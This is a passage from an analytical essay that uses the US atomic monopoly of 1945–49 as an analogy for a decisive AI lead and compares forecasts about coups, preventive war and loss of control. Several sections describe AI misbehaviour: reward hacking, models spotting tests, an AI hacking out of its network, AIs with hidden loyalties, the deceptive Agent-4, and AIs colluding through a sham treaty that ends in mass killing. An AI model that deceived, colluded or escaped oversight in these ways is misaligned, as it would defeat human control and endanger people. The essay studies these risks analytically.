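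Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the offer to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch made the terms harsher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, and he wanted to bar Security Council members from vetoing the punishment. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and could keep making more until then.

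A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan's chances of being adopted.

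Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail:

- *The order of steps.* Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game. The Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.
- *Inspection.* Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have found the targets for an American attack. A paper for the Joint Chiefs, printed in the State Department's diplomatic records, saw no realistic system that could guarantee a country was not making bombs.
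- *Soviet aims.* Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.
- *American confidence.* Many officials expected to keep the monopoly for years and thought it gave them diplomatic power.

An AI holder and its rival would also find it hard to agree on the order of steps. The holder could rebuild any interceptors it dismantled, because it would still have the designs, but the rival could not take back information about where its submarines patrolled. The rival would probably want the holder to act first, or to leave the rival with something it could use if the agreement broke down. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report tried to solve the same problem by proposing that atomic plants be spread across different countries.

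### Berlin and the limits of the monopoly

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside its occupation zone. The United States still had the only atomic bombs in the world. It sent B-29s to Britain. These were the same type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they could not carry atomic weapons. Meanwhile, American and British planes flew food and coal to about two million people in the western sectors. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

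The US nuclear monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin. It may have helped deter him from shooting down the transport planes, but he could have had other reasons to avoid a war. The United States was cautious too, and rejected a proposal by its commander in Germany, Lucius Clay, to force an armed convoy through. The Western powers kept their position in Berlin by airlifting supplies, which got past the blockade without their having to fire first.

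The bomb helped American leaders less than they had expected. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman expected great geopolitical advantages from the monopoly but did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react. Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union, and the Soviet bomb project accelerated. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, but accepted the idea of international control in late 1945 after realising the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

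### Why the United States held back

Historians usually give three reasons for American restraint. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) cautions that neither theories nor histories have fully explained important decisions about nuclear weapons, so any ranking of these reasons is uncertain.

The shortage of bombs is the simplest explanation. The Harmon Report, a May 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, considered an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The official stockpile at the end of 1948 held fewer bombs than that. The study estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The attack might even "unify the people, and increase their will to fight" (quoted in Gentile). Planners also had so little intelligence about the Soviet Union that they struggled to choose targets, and Soviet atomic facilities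 were widely scattered.

The Soviet army was the second reason. It still had 175 divisions after demobilising, while the Western powers had about 775,000 soldiers in Germany, Austria and the rest of Western Europe outside Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe think even a limited strike would probably have led to a general war, with the Soviet Union occupying much of Europe for at least a year. The threat of that occupation protected the Soviet Union somewhat as a nuclear deterrent would today.

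The third reason was moral and political. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. Many also believed their country should never strike first. Truman had stopped the atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945 and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, according to a diary entry quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*.

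However, American war plans relied on atomic attacks against Soviet cities. The moral objection was therefore mostly to starting a war, and much less to killing civilians once a war had begun. Such an objection weakens when leaders can describe an attack as defence. Anderson argued that an enemy that built a force intended to destroy the United States had already committed an act of war.

Complacency probably mattered as well. In April 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned Truman that the United States would almost certainly not keep its lead indefinitely (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). But a later war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Officials who thought they had another seven years felt little pressure to act in 1949.

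These explanations are hard to separate because there was never a time when the United States had many bombs and the Soviet Union had both no bombs and a weak army. By 1950, when the American stockpile reached 299, the Soviet Union had tested its own weapon. The United States refrained from attacking when its weapon was powerful but insufficient. This gives much less evidence about what it would have done if it could have disarmed the Soviet Union in a day with little harm to itself or its allies.

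### Where the comparison with AI breaks

Some features of the 1940s would probably recur. The rival would work harder to catch up, the holder would know that its lead was temporary, and domestic politics would influence the holder's offers to foreign governments. But most of the reasons for restraint could be weaker than they were then.

| | United States, 1945–49 | A holder of decisive AI | Likely effect on restraint |
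|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of weapons | A few dozen bombs until 1948 | Unlimited copies of software, but a limited number of interceptors and drones | Weaker for cyberattacks, similar for other weapons |
| Knowledge of targets | Very poor | Possibly excellent | Weaker |
| What the rival could do in return | Occupy much of Europe | Destroy cities in the holder's own territory, if any warheads got through | Stronger while the deterrent survives |
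| Deaths caused by an attack | Millions | Possibly few, if the holder used cyberattacks or very small warheads | Weaker |
| Expected length of the lead | Many years | Perhaps months | Weaker |
| Public mood | Exhausted by a world war | Unknown | Unknown |

Zaidi and Dafoe also note that more nuclear weapons add little to a state's security once it has a secure second strike, while AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. A holder could therefore always find a reason to extend its lead, and its rival might never see a natural end to the race.

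They also warn against concluding too much from the outcome of one case, since a single large shock could have changed it. A crisis in Turkey or accurate intelligence about the Soviet bomb project might have given the advocates of war a much stronger argument. They recommend studying how officials reached their decisions rather than relying on peace in 1949 as the evidence.

### Whether nuclear superiority wins disputes

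Statistical studies can draw on more cases, though none of them involves a state that could safely disarm a nuclear power. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig (2013) examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, which involved 26 pairs of opponents. The state with more warheads achieved its basic aims in 14 of the 26 pairs (54 percent), and the state with fewer did so in 4 (15 percent). The advantage remained when he controlled for other differences between the states. Kroenig argues that a state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can take greater risks in a crisis.

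Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann were more sceptical in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. Nuclear-armed states got their way about 20 percent of the time, and other states about 32 percent. After accounting for other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more successful.

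These results conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig asked whether having more warheads helps when both sides have nuclear weapons, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having any nuclear weapons helps, including against countries that have none. Sechser and Fuhrmann also counted only attempts to change the other side's behaviour, but a state in Kroenig's data could succeed by keeping what it already had. A larger arsenal might therefore help a government keep what it has without helping it take things from others.

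Both studies have weaknesses. Kroenig's observations are not independent, because several come from the same crisis and each pair of states appears twice, once for each side. If four of the successes had gone to the side with fewer warheads, the count would have been ten to eight instead of fourteen to four. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data may miss the easiest victories, because a government that expects to lose may give way before anyone threatens it. Recorded threats therefore tend to involve unusually determined opponents. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this and got the same result, but such a correction depends on assumptions about cases that nobody observed.

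Their theory suggests that AI could be more useful for coercion than nuclear weapons have been. They argue that a compellent threat works best when a state could simply seize what it wants, or could punish the other side without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons do neither well, because they ruin the territory they are meant to win, and using them over a modest dispute would do the state enormous political damage. A holder with superior drones might be able to seize a disputed island intact, and it could use a good enough cyberweapon to shut down a port for a week and then let it reopen. The poor record of nuclear blackmail is therefore weak evidence that AI-enabled blackmail would fail.

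But the rival's nuclear weapons would limit what the holder could demand, as in Fearon's comparison with an auction. Winter-Levy, who calls such a contest a "balance of nerves", told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic resources and still cannot make it give up things it cares about. A holder with subnuclear dominance would probably win more disputes over islands, trade and shipping, but not disputes over the survival of the rival's government.

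### Who would decide

Predictions about "the holder" treat a state as if it were one person. In August 1945 it was unclear which American official controlled the next atomic bomb. Commanders initially had orders to use further bombs on Japan as soon as the bombs were ready. On August 10 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that another would soon be ready. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, replied that nobody was to use it without the president's express authority.

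Elected leaders kept that control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the weapons under civilian control, and Truman refused to transfer them to the armed forces during the Berlin blockade. But very few people knew enough to question him. In a 1949 speech that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the act's main author, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. Congress would therefore have been poorly placed to judge a proposal for preventive war.

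The armed forces might choose differently from elected leaders. In the 1940s some of the strongest support for striking first came from air force officers, who had been taught that the side that bombed first would win. Their superiors could overrule them, and the air force chief of staff removed one of them, Anderson, from his post. If the next holder relied on an AI system to assess whether a strike would work, the people who built and ran the system would have similar influence, and a president would find their advice harder to check than the officers' advice.

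Many of those people could be company employees. The US government owned the atomic bomb from the start, while private firms now do most of the work on advanced AI. A company's staff may be the first to realise that a capability is decisive. They could not disarm a nuclear power without the state's missiles, satellites and submarines, but they might be able to carry out a large cyberattack on their own. A government could take over the project, but it would probably still need the staff to run it, so they would have some power to refuse.

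A small group might also seize control of the state itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could reduce that need:

- *Open loyalty to one leader.* A head of state or company executive replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
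- *Hidden loyalty.* Someone secretly trains AI systems to serve them, and the army or government later adopts those systems without knowing.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons.

Suppose a coup needs 100 people and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Real soldiers influence one another, so the first figure is too low for an army that follows its commanders and perhaps too high for one in which a single refusal encourages others. In either case, replacing people with obedient machines leaves fewer people who could refuse. The same calculation applies to an order to attack another country.

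Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, search it for hidden loyalties and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. A secret military project would make all three harder, because fewer outsiders could check what its AI was built to do. Fearon, who cites their work in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any safeguard would let people trust even their own government with godlike powers. He concludes that if AI could provide such powers, racing to get them first would make little sense.

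A group that took power this way might spend years securing its position at home instead of starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could then make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". Voters and legislators could no longer restrain the group, so a forecast based on American public opinion in the 1940s would not apply.

### Restraint or domination

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect considerable restraint. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States did not fully exploit its atomic monopoly because its leaders feared public opposition and did not want another war or to look like aggressors. He expects ethical, political and international norms to keep constraining states, even if one of them could carry out a disarming strike. He adds that technological superiority often fails to produce political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

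These examples are good evidence that conquest would not be easy. They are less relevant to a holder that only wants to destroy missiles or data centres, since it would not have to govern anyone afterwards. The atomic monopoly is also weaker evidence that a holder would show restraint than Winter-Levy suggests, because American leaders had strong military reasons to hold back as well as moral ones.

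Hendrycks and colleagues make the opposite comparison, likening a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But superior weapons did not win that war by themselves. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, and he besieged the Aztec capital with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. The Aztecs also had no way to destroy Spanish cities, so the comparison applies only to a rival that has already lost its nuclear deterrent.

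Still, both predictions could be right about the same holder. Winter-Levy predicts what its leaders would choose to do, while Hendrycks and colleagues describe what they would be able to do. A rival that has lost its deterrent would be vulnerable even if the holder's current leaders chose restraint. It would also have to worry about the next president, or about whoever might seize control of the holder's AI.

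While the rival can still land 15 warheads on the holder's cities, it is safer to predict that the holder will show restraint on vital matters and apply more pressure in smaller disputes. If the deterrent fails, the 1940s give much weaker reason to expect restraint. Conquest would still be expensive, so the holder would more likely demand that the rival give up its nuclear weapons or stop developing advanced AI.

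Even a defenceless rival might refuse the holder's demands. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance that the holder will attack if it refuses, and counts an attack as a loss of 100. Refusing then has an expected loss of 30, so the rival should accept a single demand that would lose it 10. But if it expects three more demands of the same size, giving in will eventually lose it 40, so it should refuse the first. Handing over its missiles would leave it unable to resist later demands, so it would have to count all of them before agreeing. A demand to stop developing AI would have much the same effect despite looking more moderate, because without advanced AI the rival could not keep its missiles safe for long.

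## Comparing the gloomy and optimistic scenarios

A forecast of where the race ends has to combine guesses about disarming strikes, leads, rivals and holders into one story. The best-known stories disagree mainly about how much military power AI gives its owner and whether the owner can control it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three groups along these lines:

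- *Dominance.* The first actor to build superintelligence keeps it under control and can cheaply overpower everyone else.
- *Extinction.* Superintelligence is just as powerful, but humans lose control of it and either die out or permanently lose their power.
- *Replacement.* AI takes over much of people's work, but it produces no decisive weapon and does not end human civilisation.

The first two doctrines differ mainly on whether developers could control a superintelligence. Someone who expects it to outwit every military needs a good reason to think its developers could still restrain it.

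A story can also be unlikely as a whole even when each step is plausible. If it depends on five independent steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about a third.

### Domination, war or loss of control

Alex Amadori and co-authors give one of the starkest forecasts in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). They assume that states fail to agree on any way to prevent dangerous AI, and then reason in three steps:

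1. AI takes over AI research, and the resulting intelligence explosion keeps widening the leader's lead.
2. The lead turns into overwhelming military power.
3. The superpowers foresee this and race to get there first.

The race can then end in three ways. One superpower dominates the world permanently, a trailing superpower attacks while it still can, or the AI escapes human control.

The second step is the most doubtful. The military value of a lead depends heavily on the rival's countermeasures, and Fearon doubts that any lead would defeat a well-protected nuclear arsenal. Amadori and co-authors partly allow for this, since their forecast applies only if AI can provide such an advantage. They expect trouble even if progress stalls earlier, because weaker AI might still undermine mutual assured destruction, cause mass unemployment and flood democracies with manipulative media. That is a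 fair defence of their pessimism, but they can't also claim that the race has only three possible endings, since a lasting stalemate, like the one between the United States and North Korea, would be a fourth.

War also requires the trailing state to notice the danger in time. IAPS thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond. A much faster one might take China by surprise, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. War is therefore most likely at intermediate speeds. A leading state that hides its progress well makes war less likely, but makes its own dominance or a loss of control more likely.

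*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates probabilities for a similar set of outcomes. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try to make one nation dominant, and its guess is that only a quarter of such attempts would avoid catastrophe. It gives a one-third chance that the project will instead try to share power among several nations, with three quarters of those attempts avoiding catastrophe. The overall probabilities are about 17 percent for one dominant nation, 25 percent for several powers and 58 percent for catastrophe.

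These estimates are one person's guesses, but they show what the total risk depends on. If half of the attempts at domination avoided catastrophe, the risk would fall from 58 to 42 percent. It would fall by the same amount if those attempts stayed as dangerous but the leading project became twice as likely to choose shared power. By these estimates, changing what governments want could reduce the risk as much as a large improvement in technical safety.

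### How people could lose control of AI

Loss of control is also the third danger that Rendall and colleagues see in an AI race, after defeat by a rival and war. They argue that it could begin with ordinary training. Developers reward an AI when it seems to do what they want, but capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even an AI that behaves perfectly in training may have learned the wrong goal, because many goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended is *misaligned*. Testing might not reveal misalignment, since advanced models can often recognise tests and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

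A misaligned AI could be dangerous without hating people or being conscious. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and an AI can achieve little once it is switched off. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage gives the example of an AI that hacks its way out of its network so that nobody can interfere with its goal of maximising mathematical understanding.

Amadori and colleagues describe a sudden path, in which a single AI cooperates until it is strong enough to take over, and a gradual one, in which people hand economic, political and social functions to AI one at a time. The gradual path might be harder to stop, because each handover would benefit whoever made it.

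Rivalry between states would give such an AI more options. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code and detailed engineering instructions to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A rival about to lose its deterrent would find this offer hard to refuse. If it accepted, the holder would lose its lead, and humanity might lose control at the same time.

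The weakest assumption in this argument is that a dangerous goal would arise in training and stay hidden until it was too late. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain rewards. This is good evidence that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but much weaker evidence that an AI would pursue a secret plan for years. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, in which she found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. In a survey the same year, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

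Some optimists think a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover the right moral values and act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and an AI could understand what is right without caring about it.

### Whether racing faster is safer

Brundage argues that a race makes all these problems worse because careful work takes time. Leading companies used to hold a finished model back for months, but by 2025 outsiders often had only days or weeks to test one. Known types of problem were still reaching users, which Brundage gives as a reason to doubt that testing had simply become more efficient. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered people, and AI coding tools sometimes faked solutions.

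He expects the same habits to produce four kinds of crisis as the stakes rise:

- *A flash war.* Automated weapons on both sides react to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene.
- *A preventive war.* A government fears that a rival's AI will soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent.
- *A catastrophic attack with AI's help.* A state, terrorist group or individual uses AI to carry out a biological attack or a devastating cyberattack.
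- *Loss of control.* A misaligned AI escapes.

A flattering chatbot is very different from any of these scenarios. OpenAI could withdraw its model with little loss, and a company might take far more care with a system that it thought could escape. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did, so caution could disappear just when the race was closest. Brundage does not think disaster is inevitable. He wants common safety standards, ways to check compliance and rewards for joining.

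Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. She argues that states blunder into crises mainly because they cannot tell what their rivals can do or where those rivals draw their red lines. Between 1945 and 1962, for example, this uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A long period in which everyone suspects that AGI is near would therefore be especially dangerous, and a quick, visible arrival would shorten it. AGI could then help leaders simulate how an opponent might read a blockade or a troop movement. Governments and companies would each run their own systems, but agree on how to test them and present the results.

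The commitment problem is a serious difficulty for this argument. Better information prevents wars that start by mistake, but it can encourage a declining state to start one on purpose. If an accurate simulation showed the rival that it would be defenceless in a year, the rival would have more reason to attack before then. Kreps could reply that early warning also gives both sides more time to bargain. That reply works if the holder can offer something the rival can rely on.

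Kreps and Brundage also differ on timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so moving faster might still leave more than a decade for testing. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The latest forecasts by Lifland and colleagues are much closer to Brundage's timetable, which leaves very little room to shorten the period of ambiguity.

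Suppose the ambiguous period carries a 2 percent risk of war each year. The total risk is about 18 percent over ten years and about 6 percent over three, so arriving seven years earlier avoids 12 percentage points of risk. Kreps's advice is then right if the rush raises the chance of losing control by 5 points, but Brundage's is right if the increase is 15 points. If racing also led both sides to hide more and so doubled the yearly risk of war, the benefit of arriving earlier would shrink to about 7 points.

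Kreps assumes that AI development will be open enough for governments to follow test results and the scale of training. Brundage's account of competition gives reason to doubt that a fast race would be that open. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival hides its own, and suggests starting with measures that are easy to check, such as tracking computing power and energy use.

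### Two endings from the same crisis

*AI 2027* turns these arguments into a story with two endings. In both, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research and finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is deceiving it. China is only a few months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep going.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going:

1. A successor, Agent-5, persuades the US military that China's AI is designing terrifying weapons. In Beijing, Chinese AI makes the same argument about America.
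2. Both countries let AI run new industrial zones, which make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. They build interceptors, drone swarms and other advanced weapons.
3. In 2029 the two governments agree to stop. Each replaces its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed system that is supposed to want both countries to flourish.
4. The agreement is a sham. The American and Chinese AIs have different goals, but they have made their own bargain, and Consensus-1 serves them.
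5. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Neither state ever uses its new weapons against the other. Their fear of each other matters only because it leads them to hand more power to AI.

The fourth step looks hardest to believe, because two AIs would have to strike a secret bargain while inspectors from rival countries watched the replacement. In the scenario, this is possible because the AIs propose the treaty and design the new hardware, so the inspectors rely on the systems they are supposed to check. But governments could avoid this dependence by using older, weaker AI for inspections, much as investigators do in the other ending.

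In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to pause. Engineers cut Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, so the copies have to communicate in English. Investigators question isolated copies, which contradict one another because they can no longer agree on a story. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so the pause uses up much of the American lead. The president makes up for this by forcing other US companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

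OpenBrain later builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and it cooperates in return for resources in deep space. The public gets access to AI, and a period of great prosperity begins.

This ending is happy mainly because the committee's 10 to 20 members use their power well, although some had fantasised about taking over the world. All members can see one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for one to plot against the others but does not protect the public from the committee as a whole. The best defence of the scenario is that people who can read an AI's reasoning can detect both misalignment and secret training to serve a particular person. The main danger would then be bad decisions the committee makes openly, which technical tests cannot prevent.

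The AI Futures Project has since proposed a safer plan, called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In an interview described by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo stressed that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction. It would replace the race with about ten years of slower, more open development.

Whether governments would accept such a delay depends on how they compare winning with losing control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests once the harm from losing control exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. Suppose a state that races has a 90 percent chance of a victory worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of losing control. Racing is then not worthwhile if the state values losing control at less than −900. Most leaders would probably consider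 extinction far worse than that, but many would put its probability well below 10 percent.

### If deterrence holds but small groups gain dangerous weapons

Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive. His main worry is instead that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. States can deter one another from using such weapons and have to consider the risk of infecting their own people, but a terrorist may not care about retaliation or infection.

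Fearon points out that if anyone could design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Suppose one person in 100 million would, or 80 people in total. If each had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 55 percent. If safeguards cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 8 percent.

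The doubtful step is turning a design into a working weapon. Fearon notes that making and spreading an agent on a large scale is a separate problem from designing it, and easier for authorities to detect. Experts also disagree about whether anyone can design an effective pandemic pathogen. However, a pathogen that spreads by itself would need much less manufacturing, and AI might help people solve practical problems as well as theoretical ones. AI could also speed up vaccine development, though a vaccine would have to reach billions of people.

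He also expects AI to make propaganda more effective. He thinks many competing campaigns would probably leave people unsure whom to trust, which would make it harder for a society to respond to an epidemic or anything else that requires cooperation. He considers it fanciful that one government could make huge majorities believe whatever it liked.

The United States and China would share an interest in stopping these attacks, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But biology has so many peaceful uses that forbidden work would be hard to identify. This danger does not depend on any state having a superweapon, and winning the race would not remove it.

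### A coalition that wins and then shares

Some people hope that a group of democracies will win the race and use its victory generously. Amadori and colleagues quote *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines an "eternal 1991" where democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. They also quote Aschenbrenner's plan for reaching that outcome, in which the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept common safety rules and limits on spreading the technology.

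For the optimistic scenario to work, the coalition has to stay ahead, keep control of its AI, avoid a war and remain democratic. It also has to make an offer that China believes, which seems the least likely part. If the United States makes the offer while China can still attack, it does so before victory is certain, but if it waits until China is helpless, China has no way to enforce the promise.

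Aschenbrenner answers that China would accept because it had no better choice. That might well be true if China had already lost its nuclear deterrent, but otherwise it could refuse and rely on its missiles. The plan therefore depends on the United States gaining a strategic monopoly without provoking an attack in the process, which Rendall and colleagues think would be difficult. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

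Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would at least let the United States slow down to make its AI safe. But a three-month lead allows at most three months of extra safety work, and only if the government chooses to use it that way. Amadori and colleagues note that supporters of this route do not confidently predict its success. The supporters present it as a reason to compete, so their argument is a weak basis for a forecast.

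### Commitments that AI could enforce

If the main obstacle to peace is that a strong state cannot bind itself to keep its promises, AI might help. Rendall and colleagues cite several writers, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think AI could monitor arms control agreements and let countries make commitments they could not break.

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, proposes an ambitious version in which the United States would build a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States would give up the option of conquest, which it may not want anyway, and other countries would have less reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

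The essay itself raises a serious objection. A commitment is fully binding only if the United States cannot retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or bomb the data centres where it runs. Americans would have to hand military and political power to the AI permanently, which many would consider insane. Other countries would also struggle to verify that they had done so, because inspectors would have to judge whether the AI could defeat everyone who might try to disable it.

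The essay replies that control could pass to the AI gradually, with no single moment when people lost the power to take it back. A partial commitment could still reduce the danger, but only if it were fairly reliable. In the earlier example of a preventive war that does little damage, the rival would prefer to wait only if it thought the commitment had at least an 83 percent chance of holding.

This idea is in tension with the fear of losing control. A machine is useful as a guarantor because its owner cannot overrule it, but that would also make it dangerous if it were misaligned. The sham treaty in *AI 2027* shows how such a guarantee might go wrong.

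### Enough for everyone

Rendall and colleagues also consider the hope that AI will make the world so rich that countries have little left to fight over, citing Eric Drexler as well as MacAskill and Moorhouse. Suppose the world economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while one country's share falls from 20 to 10 percent. That country's income still rises fivefold, from 20 to 100, so a war would put much more at risk.

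Growth cannot supply everything that states want. Only one state can control Taiwan, for example, or be the strongest power. The country in the example would also be far weaker relative to the rest of the world, so it might fear for its safety despite its wealth. Abundance makes it cheaper for a holder to offer compensation, but a rival that expects to lose its deterrent needs security more than money. Abundance therefore seems more likely to settle disputes about trade and resources than to remove the fear that drives a preventive war.

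### Countries outside the race

Most countries will build neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. Amadori and co-authors use the name *Vassal's Wager* for the strategy of joining one superpower and hoping that it wins. The strategy succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, avoids a major war, keeps control of its AI, and then respects its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If the superpower has a 50 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the other three conditions, the strategy succeeds only about 26 percent of the time.

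That figure makes the wager look worse than it is, because a major war or a runaway AI would also harm neutral countries. The better comparison is between how the winner would treat allied and neutral countries afterwards. Suppose the patron would be 80 percent likely to respect its ally's sovereignty if it won, and the patron's enemy would be 20 percent likely to do so. If each superpower is equally likely to win, the ally has a 50 percent chance of keeping its sovereignty if the world survives the race. Neutrality is better only if the winner would be more than 50 percent likely to respect a neutral country's sovereignty.

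Allies may also be able to bargain. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which offered money and energy in return for American AI and data centres, and describes it as a valued partner rather than a vassal. This shows what an ally can obtain while the United States still needs partners, but a state with automated factories and a strategic monopoly might not need any.

Countries that supply the AI industry have the strongest bargaining position. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's programme by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but Amadori and co-authors expect the superpowers to replace these suppliers within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons and could threaten to use them to stop a dangerous AI project, but it would be unclear exactly what would trigger an attack, and carrying one out would be suicidal.

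Forethought's essay advises middle powers to use their influence early. They could host data centres, invest in AI companies and keep a second-strike capability if they have one. They could also credibly threaten to sell chips to China if the United States denied them advanced AI. A more extreme suggestion is to demand kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promises. The essay concedes that these measures could make war more likely, because more countries would have the means to start one.

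The best strategy also depends on what the superpowers want from AI. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, compares three situations:

- If both superpowers treat AI as a weapon and lock it away, a middle power has to choose a patron and prove that it can keep secrets.
- If both treat it as something to sell, like oil, a middle power mainly needs enough income to buy it and can trade with both.
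- If the United States locks its AI away while China sells cheaply, a middle power must choose between an expensive place at the frontier and a cheaper alternative that could leave it behind.

A decisive superweapon would push the world towards the first situation, where middle powers have the least freedom. Few could avoid this by building their own AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* questions whether full control of their own AI is realistic for them, given the energy, computing power and money it would take.

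*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The members would have more power together than separately, but a superpower could offer each of them a good deal for leaving. The coalition would last only if its members feared superintelligence more than they wanted that deal.

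### Where the scenarios conflict

The table compares the scenarios on the four questions that every prediction has to answer, and on whether people stay in control of AI.

| Scenario | Can the capability disarm a nuclear power? | How long does the lead last? | What do rivals do first? | What does the holder do? | Do people keep control of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amadori and co-authors: one power dominates | Yes | Permanently | Race and lose | Rules or dictates terms | Yes |
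| Amadori and co-authors: major war | Rivals expect that it soon will | War cuts it short | Attack | Fights before it is ready | Yes, until the war |
| Rendall and colleagues: loss of control | Uncertain | Makes little difference | Race | Loses the power to decide | No |
| Brundage: safety suffers in a race | Leaders may fear so | Probably short | Race, and perhaps attack | Uses AI before it is safe | In doubt |
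| *AI 2027*: race ending | Never tested | A few months | Build weapons, then sign a treaty | Signs the same treaty | No |
| Fearon: danger from small groups | No | Makes little difference | Strengthen their deterrents | Gains little from nuclear rivals | He takes no position |
| Kreps: fast and visible arrival | Not specified | Not specified | Watch and adjust | Shares some information | Assumed |
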